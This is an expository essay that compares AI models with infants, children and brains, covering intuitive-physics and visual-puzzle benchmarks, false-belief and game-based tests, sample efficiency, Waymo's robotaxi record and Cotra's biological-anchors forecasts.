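Some psychologists think children don't have to learn their earliest abilities. The ARC-AGI puzzles rely on core knowledge, an idea from one such theory by Elizabeth Spelke and her collaborators. According to the theory, infants' core knowledge includes expecting objects to move along continuous paths, keep existing when out of sight, and affect one another on contact.

Much of the evidence comes from violation-of-expectation experiments. Researchers show an infant a possible event and an impossible one, such as a ball passing through a wall, and time how long she looks at each. Infants only a few months old often look longer at the impossible event, which suggests that it surprises them.

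The psychologist Jean Piaget thought infants slowly develop the idea that objects still exist when out of sight, by seeing and handling things. Experiments on young infants have made such a slow process less likely, but they can't easily rule out learning, because even a five-month-old has had months of visual experience. Psychologists still disagree about how much of core knowledge is innate.

If the ability is innate, evolution supplied it, and engineers have to supply it some other way. They might have to design it in, or a model might be able to learn it from enough video. Experiments on machines can help show which, even if the dispute about infants continues.

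### Intuitive physics on video

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, tested AI models on four principles: objects keep existing, keep their shape, move continuously and can't pass through one another. Each scene comes in four versions. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick on it:

| | Ball goes straight on | Ball changes course |
|---|---|---|
| No brick | Possible | Impossible |
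| Brick in the way | Impossible | Possible |

A model that always rates straight motion as more plausible will be right half the time, the same as guessing. To do better, it has to take account of the brick.

Some of the models predict what comes next in a video, so the researchers could measure their surprise much as psychologists do with infants. If $\hat{x}_i$ is the model's prediction for part $i$ of a video and $x_i$ is what happens, its surprise is the average error:

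$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert$$

The model is right about a pair of videos if $S$ is higher for the impossible one. Multimodal language models, which take pictures or video as well as text, just had to say whether a video was plausible. The table compares results on IntPhys 2 with those on the original IntPhys, which had much simpler scenes:

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
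|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA (predicts video) | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 (predicts video) | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos (predicts video) | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (language model) | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | – | 96.4% |

V-JEPA's score of 98.3% shows that a system can learn to expect objects to behave normally, at least in simple scenes, without built-in rules about objects. This weakens the argument that a machine would need innate core knowledge, though it doesn't show that infants learn the same way.

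The fall to 53.8% is a good example of performance without robust competence. IntPhys 2 has realistic scenery and moving cameras, and it keeps objects out of sight for longer. A child who expects a toy to stay put in a laboratory presumably expects the same at home, but V-JEPA's success didn't carry over to the harder scenes. Memory may be part of the problem, since some of these models can process only 16 frames at a time and the videos last about ten seconds.

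The people in the comparison were paid annotators, and nobody has given IntPhys 2 to infants. V-JEPA passes the first IntPhys, whose simple scenes are closer to what infants see in experiments. So the results show that AI falls far short of adults, but not that it falls short of infants.

### Picture puzzles for children

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, compared models with children directly. Their benchmark's 388 picture questions need little language or knowledge. In one, tangled lines connect a cup, a newspaper and an apple core to coloured bins, and the solver has to say which bin each item leads to. Others involve mazes, matching shapes, and counting the blocks in a stack when some are hidden.

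Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, while GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. Counting blocks was especially hard for the models. No leading commercial model got more than 20.5% of those questions right, while the adults got them all right.

The children took a shorter test of 20 questions, with 20 children in each of four age groups: 3, 6, 10 and 12. Gemini beat the average three-year-old but was about 20 percentage points behind the six-year-olds, and most of the other leading models were below the three-year-olds. That 20-point gap is only four questions, and all the children came from one school. The name "BabyVision" also exaggerates how easy some of the puzzles are, since adults got only 78% on those about unfolding a cube.

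*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested children and AI models on ten tasks of 50 questions each, such as reading a clock, choosing a missing jigsaw piece and tracing a path. Children aged six and seven averaged 95.3, compared with 67.3 for GPT-5 and 65.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only three children took part, far too few to establish what is normal for that age, but the gap is large enough that the models were probably behind most six-year-olds. When a picture showed a cat with five legs, models often answered that it had four, so what they had learned about cats seems to have overridden what was in the picture.

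#### How fast the gap is closing

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 fifteen months later. Both have taken KidVis and part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning for which Khoja and Hiscott give the scores:

| Test | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KidVis | 95.3 | 40.1 | 67.3 | 49% |
| SPACE (part) | 88.9 | 43.8 | 70.8 | 60% |

If models kept gaining points on KidVis at this rate, they would catch up with the children around the end of 2026. If the gap instead halved every fifteen months, they would still be 14 points behind then. Progress on intuitive physics was much slower. On IntPhys 2, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 52.3% and the later Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller kind of model, scored 55.6%, both close to chance.

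BabyVision's published results cover a single generation of models, so they can't show a trend. All the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have replaced them several times since. The scores are good evidence that a model can be very good at mathematics and poor at tracing a line, but weak evidence that the best models of late 2026 still have this gap.

### Do later abilities rest on earlier ones?

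Children learn to keep track of objects before they learn to reason about machines. Some researchers infer that the later ability depends on the earlier one, and that a model without the earlier one can't truly have the later. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) report the largest test of this idea. They gave 230 models 1,503 questions on 12 abilities, which they arranged roughly in the order of Piaget's stages.

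People did well on all 12 abilities. The models did significantly better on the late abilities, such as mechanical reasoning, than on the early ones, such as understanding that hidden objects still exist. A model's score on a late ability also didn't correlate with its scores on the early abilities that supposedly support it. Performance on the late abilities improved with model size, but performance on the early ones improved less, or not at all.

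These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that any mind must acquire the early abilities before the late ones. Li and colleagues defend a version of that claim by arguing that the models' late abilities may not be real, because models can do well on such questions by matching patterns. When they altered pictures so that the correct answer changed, they found that larger models relied on shortcuts instead of coming closer to understanding. This criticism is fair for models that only answer multiple-choice questions, but much less convincing for a model that finds a long proof which a computer then checks.

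The division into early and late abilities is also debatable. Li and colleagues put understanding what others want among the latest, but Spelke's theory includes agents in the core knowledge of infants. One of Li and colleagues' tests of object permanence uses a ball hidden under cups that someone then shuffles. A model could fail it by losing track of the right cup, even if it represents the ball as still existing. The models may therefore be weak at whatever is hard to see and hard to put into words, rather than at whatever children learn first.

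### False beliefs

False-belief tests are the opposite case, because models pass them and people dispute what that means. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look. Most children under four choose the box, where the marble is, while older children increasingly choose the basket, where Sally thinks it is.

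Dhole notes that most tests like this are trivial for leading models when presented as text. But books and websites discuss the Sally–Anne test at length, so models have had plenty of chances to learn the answer. Earlier studies also found that simple changes to such stories could make models fail. For example, if the box is made of glass, Sally will see the marble when she comes back, but a system that has only learned how these stories usually end will still answer "the basket".

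The answer keys can be unreliable too. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked 117 people questions from nine benchmarks, mostly on social judgement. On average, people agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time. For the two benchmarks that test reasoning about other people's minds, agreement was about 68%, as inferred from the results for the other seven. Some of the disagreement may come from the format, since people rated each option on a sliding scale instead of choosing one. But a model that scores 95% on such a test may match the test writers' answers more often than ordinary people do.

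#### Games instead of stories

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) avoided these problems by having people and models play games. Mentalization means working out what others believe and intend, and using that to decide what to do. In the first game, which lasts 150 rounds, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while the employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by predicting the employer, who is also adapting to the employee.

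The second game is rock-paper-scissors against three computer opponents that reason to different depths. The simplest doesn't consider what the player is thinking. The next anticipates the player's move, and the third also accounts for the player anticipating its move. To play best, a player must work out how deeply the opponent reasons and then reason exactly one step further.

GPT-5 earned about as much as people in the first game. In the second, it earned more than people did against every opponent. People's results got slightly worse as the opponents became more sophisticated, while GPT-5's improved. DeepSeek's model did worse than people in both games.

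Asking a model to predict the employer's choice before making its own also helped, raising GPT-4.1 to the human level in the first game. Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved, even though its predictions were worse than a coin toss, so a higher score doesn't always mean better insight into the opponent.

The study included 251 people and 2,099 AI players, which were repeated runs of only four models. The conditions also favoured the models, which saw a written record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember earlier rounds and choose within three or four seconds. Every opponent was a computer program, so a player could win by spotting a pattern in its moves without representing anyone's beliefs. Sohail and colleagues accept that their design doesn't fully separate competence from performance.

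Still, GPT-5 can anticipate an adaptive opponent in a game it can't have memorised move by move. That ability is useful whether or not it works as it does in people, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 has a child's other abilities. On KidVis, it scored 67 and the children scored 95.

### Helpers and hinderers

The ages attached to milestones depend on the experiment. Children usually pass the spoken false-belief test at about four, but in a 2005 experiment, 15-month-olds looked longer when someone's actions didn't match her false belief. Psychologists disagree about whether the two tests measure the same ability. Findings about infants can also be uncertain. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a long dispute about whether infants prefer kind behaviour.

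In 2007, researchers showed infants a puppet show in which a circle tries and fails to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushes it up, and in another a square pushes it down. Infants as young as six months then nearly always reached for the helper rather than the hinderer. After running controls for several simpler explanations, the researchers concluded that babies judge others by how they treat third parties.

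They had missed one. At the top of the hill, the circle bounced up and down. In 2012, a group led by Damian Scarf repeated the experiment with the bouncing in different places:

| When the circle bounced | If infants like helpers | If infants like bouncing | What infants chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| After it was helped | Helper | Helper | Helper |
| After it was hindered | Helper | Hinderer | Hinderer |
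| Both times | Helper | No preference | No preference |

The first row is the original experiment, which couldn't distinguish the two explanations. The results in the other two rows favour the bouncing explanation. In 2015, J. Kiley Hamlin, who had led the 2007 study, replied that small changes in Scarf's version might have kept infants from realising that the circle was trying to climb. Her new experiments supported this. In 2024, a group of 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper.

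That result doesn't prove that babies are indifferent to kindness, since a different experiment might still show a preference. But researchers took 17 years to find out that a famous result was much less certain than it had seemed. Anyone who says that AI lacks something every six-month-old has should check how strong the evidence about six-month-olds is. The picture puzzles provide a better-supported comparison, because Chen and colleagues tested children on the same questions as the models.

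AI researchers could work through such a dispute much faster. A laboratory can test a baby only a few times before she gets bored or grows older, but it can give a model thousands of altered versions of a test in an afternoon.

### A missing foundation or poor eyesight

If the best models still fail some puzzles that a six-year-old can solve, they may lack a foundation that general thought depends on, which would make their success elsewhere brittle. Or they may just interpret images poorly, which better training could fix without changing how they reason.

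Khoja and Hiscott favour the second explanation. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual IQ test, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text instead of pictures, and with text they did better than most people. Enlarging an ARC-AGI puzzle without changing its logic also lowered models' scores considerably. A person would hardly notice the difference, so the models seem to have trouble taking in the puzzle rather than reasoning about it.

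The comparison with text isn't conclusive, though. Whoever writes the description has already divided the picture into objects and decided which details matter, which is a large part of what core knowledge is supposed to do.

Chen and colleagues blame a "verbalization bottleneck". They think models turn pictures into something like language before reasoning about them, and lose whatever is hard to describe, such as the exact course of a curve. To see if practice would help, they trained a small model on 1,400 similar puzzles. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on following lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. This is only mild evidence against an easy repair, because they tested one small model and the practice puzzles were easier for it than those in the benchmark. Making models bigger didn't help much either. In the same family of models, going from 8 billion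 to 235 billion parameters raised the score from 13.1% to only 22.2%.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking for results on which they disagree:

| Experiment | If a foundation is missing | If the weakness is in vision |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model to solve BabyVision, then change the style of the pictures | Its score collapses, as V-JEPA's did on IntPhys 2 | Its score stays high |
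| Describe unusual events with hidden objects in words | The model makes childish mistakes here too | It answers correctly |
| Improve a model's vision and nothing else | It also gets better at unfamiliar problems without pictures | Only its work with pictures improves |

The second experiment is cheap, and anyone with access to a model could run it. The third would be the most informative, because a foundation ought to support more than vision. It would also be the hardest, since companies usually change many things at once between models.

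For still pictures, poor visual perception is the better explanation so far. GPT-5 closed about half of the gap between GPT-4o and people in fifteen months, which would be surprising if progress required a new kind of system. For video, where models had scored barely above chance, a missing foundation remains a serious possibility. Such a gap would matter most for robots and other systems that must act among moving objects.

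## How much experience and computation learning takes in brains and in machines

Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves for each unit of experience. The children who solved the picture puzzles had probably never practised on anything like them, whereas a small model barely improved after training on 1,400 practice puzzles. Chollet and many others think sample efficiency is closer to general intelligence than any test score is, because a developer can raise a score just by adding data. It also matters for autonomy, because an autonomous system would have to learn some things, such as how a particular client reacts, from few examples.

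People seem to learn from far less experience than machines do, but the size of the gap depends on what counts as experience, and by one count a four-year-old has had more than a large language model.

### Two ways to count

A child hears roughly 100 million words by age ten. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, a figure Patel quotes in his interview with Karpathy. That is about 11 trillion words, or 110,000 times as many as the child hears.

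LeCun prefers to count raw sensory data. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that her eyes send her brain about 2 megabytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600\ \text{s} \times 2 \times 10^6\ \text{bytes/s} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

At about four bytes per token, Llama 3's text comes to 6 × 10^13 bytes, half as much.

The word count covers only language, but a child often hears the word "cup" while she is holding one, which makes the word much easier to learn. The count also doesn't measure how much each learner ends up knowing. Llama 3 can answer questions about contract law and organic chemistry, so some of its extra words taught it things a child doesn't know.

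The byte count treats all data as equally useful, although two views of a room a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. The figure of 2 megabytes a second is a rough guess that assumes one byte a second for each of about two million nerve fibres. More importantly, children who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still learn to talk and reason, so most of the bytes counted can't be necessary for either.

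The word count is the better comparison for language and reasoning, and by that measure the gap is enormous. The byte count is more relevant to physical understanding. It plausibly explains why a model that has read about falling objects may still be bad at predicting where one will land.

### Models with a child's share of words

Researchers can also train a model on only as many words as a child hears. Dhole tested two such small models on 209 child-development questions. They had trained on 10 million and 100 million words, roughly what a child hears in one year and in ten. They averaged 52.2% and 53.6%, so the model trained on ten times as much data answered only about three more questions correctly.

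So training a model this way on as many words as a child encounters doesn't produce a child's ability to reason, though other methods might. Both models used GPT-2's 2019 design and learned only from text. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, and a young child might not have understood the wording either.

### Twenty hours behind the wheel

The 17-year-old in LeCun's example, who may learn to drive in 20 hours, has been awake for about 93,000 hours by then. The lessons make up about 0.02% of her waking experience. Before her first lesson she could already judge distances and guess that a child might run after a ball, and she had watched other people drive for years. The lessons mostly taught her the controls and the rules of the road.

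This explains how the teenager does it, but not why a car company can't do the same with far more than 17 years of recorded driving. In the Sequoia Capital conversation with Sutton and Javed, an interviewer points out that some companies train mostly in simulation instead. Javed replies that engineers have to build the simulator, find where it differs from real roads and fix it, probably several times. A car trained this way depends on people to find its mistakes, so it isn't learning from them on its own.

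LeCun's critics also pointed to driverless taxis. Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in less than two years (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). According to the state regulator's data, it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

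Waymo's safety record is also very good. Over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had (about 185 instead of 1,026) and 95% fewer with serious injuries. These are the company's own figures, and they cover five metropolitan areas. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer of MIT says that the software keeps changing, so past miles may not show how safe today's cars are. He also objects to calling the cars autonomous, because remote staff help them when they run into trouble.

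Waymo's cars have done worse in unusual situations. Between 1 October and 6 November 2026, they drove into closed freeway lanes at least eight times. Waymo updated the software on 6 November, but within days three more cars entered lanes that cones had marked as closed (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). None of the freeway incidents caused a collision or an injury. California banned the company from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. It has since recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Federal investigators are also looking into robotaxis that passed stopped school buses, mostly after an update meant to prevent this (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

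LeCun is still right that people learn to drive efficiently, since a teenager needs to be told only once that cones close a lane. He is also right that no car can yet drive itself everywhere. But Waymo's crash figures suggest that a system can learn much less efficiently than a person and still do a job more safely, as long as the job supplies plenty of data. Such a system does worse in rare situations, where it has little data. An AI that took over office work might likewise handle common tasks well but struggle with rare ones.

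### Does evolution count as training?

A teenager's brain is also the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and if that counts as training, people may not be efficient learners.

Simple arithmetic supports Patel's point that the genome is too small to hold much knowledge. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four and so worth two bits, which makes 0.75 gigabytes, even less than he assumed. A brain has at least 100 trillion connections among some 86 billion neurons. Specifying the target of one connection takes about 36 bits, so a full wiring list would fill 450 terabytes, 600,000 times the size of the genome, which also has to encode the rest of the body. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 200 times as much as the genome.

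Evolution's contribution could still be very valuable. A short recipe for growing a brain can take an immense search to find, and Karpathy's example of a newborn zebra shows how much such a recipe can achieve.

Whether to count evolution as experience depends on the question. If the question is how much experience it takes to produce an intelligent being from nothing, both evolution and pretraining count, and the child no longer looks efficient. How fast a developed mind learns a new skill is a separate question, and the relevant comparison there is between the teenager's 20 hours and what a trained model needs for a new task. Comparing a child's 100 million words with all of a model's pretraining mixes the two questions, because it counts the model's starting point as experience but leaves out the child's, which came from evolution.

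### How much a brain computes

Some forecasters have compared brains and machines by computation instead of experience. The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication. In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP a second a computer would need to do what the human brain does. His method, which the forum user guicost describes in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?*, multiplies the number of synapses (connections between neurons) by how often each one carries a signal and by the cost of simulating a signal:

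$$(10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15}) \times (0.1\text{ to }1\text{ per second}) \times (1\text{ to }100\text{ FLOP}) = 10^{13}\text{ to }10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

Working out when each neuron should fire adds a similar amount. The top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom, mainly because nobody knows how much detail of each signal matters.

At 10^15 FLOP/s, the middle of the range, a brain does about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years. Training a language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, which comes to 6 × 10^24 FLOP for Llama 3. So training Llama 3 took about six times as much computation as a brain does in 30 years, and the model was nowhere near AGI. If Carlsmith's highest figure is right, training took only a sixteenth as much computation as the brain does. But on the middle estimate, machines already have enough computing power, and a better way of learning could matter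 more than bigger data centres.

### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used such estimates to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. She made several guesses, or "biological anchors", about how much computation it would take to train. One started from the computing power of a human brain, and another from all the computation in all animals' brains over the course of evolution. She averaged the guesses, giving more weight to the more plausible ones, and asked when developers could afford that much computation.

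If the computing power available for training grows at a constant yearly rate, the waiting time is

$$\text{years} = \frac{\log_{10}(\text{FLOP needed} / \text{FLOP available})}{\log_{10}(\text{yearly growth})}$$

"Growth" here includes better algorithms, which let developers do more with the same hardware. Cotra's full model was more complicated and had a median in the early 2050s.

#### Checking the anchors against a bee

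The anchors are useful only if a machine needs about as much computation as a brain to do the same thing. Cotra supported this assumption by arguing that vision models were about as capable as bees on visual tasks and used a similar amount of computation. Guicost checked the comparison using an experiment from 2004.

In one experiment, each bee flew into a small maze, saw a sample picture, and then chose among four others. It got sugar water if it landed on the one that matched. The bees trained on only one picture of each kind (a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape). After about 80 rewarded visits each, they had to match a sample to a new picture of the same kind, which they hadn't been trained to do. They were right about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

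A small image classifier from 2019 got 72.8% on a roughly similar task with five choices, where guicost estimates that the bees would have scored 55%. The costs were very different:

| | Bee | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used | 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s, a third of the brain | – |
| Time per picture | About 5 seconds | – |
| FLOP per picture | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^7 |

The bee used a thousand times as much computation as the machine. If the same ratio held for people, a machine could match a human brain with a thousandth of the brain's computing power, and Cotra's median forecast would move from about 2050 to 2035. But Guicost recommended moving it only to 2045.

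Even that may be too much. The five-second figure is close to a guess. A bee's brain also steers the bee and watches for danger, while the classifier only classifies. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested in a comment that the right factor was closer to 20 than 1,000. Another commenter noted that the comparison leaves out training, which takes most of a machine's computation.

The bees needed far fewer examples than the classifier and worked out matching by kind on their own. One reason may be that a bee can move as it looks, whereas a classifier has to use the image it is given. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* describes a model of a bee's brain in which flight movements produce clearer signals, so that very few neurons can recognise complex patterns.

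#### What happened to the forecast

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040, and many forecasters now expect AGI earlier than that. Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), mainly blames her assumption that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year. Efficiency has instead about tripled each year. She had relied mostly on one study of an old image-recognition task, where the easy improvements had already been made, and she said at the time that she had researched this part of the model least.

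She and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected effective computing power to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. For a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, starting in 2020, the formula above gives 2042 at the slower rate and 2032 at the faster one. When John Crox put the actual growth rates into Davidson's model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander concludes that the method was sound and one estimate was wrong. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating how much computation AGI needs was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It points out that Kokotajlo, who has praised her model, replaced its anchors with his own estimates.

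The critics are right that the anchors remain the doubtful part, but nobody can yet know how wrong the anchors were, because AGI doesn't exist and its computing requirement is unknown. Events have instead tested Cotra's forecast of growth, which was too slow, and her assumption that more computation would keep producing better AI, which has held up well.

Fast growth in computation also makes the biological anchors less important. At 10.7-fold a year, computation would grow by the full 10,000-fold width of Carlsmith's range in less than four years. But growth at that rate can't last for decades, because the hardware and electricity would soon cost more than anyone could pay. If AGI needs much more computation than developers can reach before growth slows, the biological anchors matter a great deal again.

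Holden Karnofsky makes a more modest claim for biological anchors in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. The evolution anchor is the best suited to setting an upper bound, since repeating all of evolution's computation should be more than enough to produce general intelligence. But this bound leaves out the world the animals lived in, and simulating one could greatly increase the computation needed, as *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* discusses.

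### Learning after deployment

A language model's weights stay fixed after release, as Sutton complains, but the model can still learn from its context, the text it is currently working with. Patel calculates that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of training data and about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory.

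Learning in context may work somewhat like training. Karpathy mentions research in which a model fitted a line to pairs of numbers in its prompt, apparently by an internal process resembling the one developers use to train it. If so, a trained model already contains a fast way of learning, and it could need far fewer examples to learn a new task than one would expect from the 11 trillion words.

The evidence on how far this goes is mixed. *Mind the (Data) Gap* (2025) gave Gemini Flash 2.0 and another multimodal model a growing number of labelled pictures. Extra examples soon stopped helping them, whereas older vision systems with a simple classifier on top kept improving. Both multimodal models are now old, but the limitation matters because employees are expected to keep improving after their first few examples.

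Storage is another limit. A child hears about ten million words in a year. Keeping that many in context would take more than 4 terabytes at Llama 3's rate of storage per token, which is 30 times the size of the model. Newer designs store less per token, and a model can summarise what it has read, though this loses some detail.

Machines do have one large advantage, which Sutton mentions in the Sequoia Capital interview. Once one robot has learned something, its owners can copy it, and the copies can carry on from there. Llama 3's training text, divided among 110,000 copies, comes to 100 million words each, the same as the child's. Poor sample efficiency may therefore be acceptable for skills that many users need. Copying doesn't help with knowledge specific to one office, which a system has to learn from the few examples it gets there. Sutton and Javed hope to build a system that does this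 with a trillion parameters and 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.
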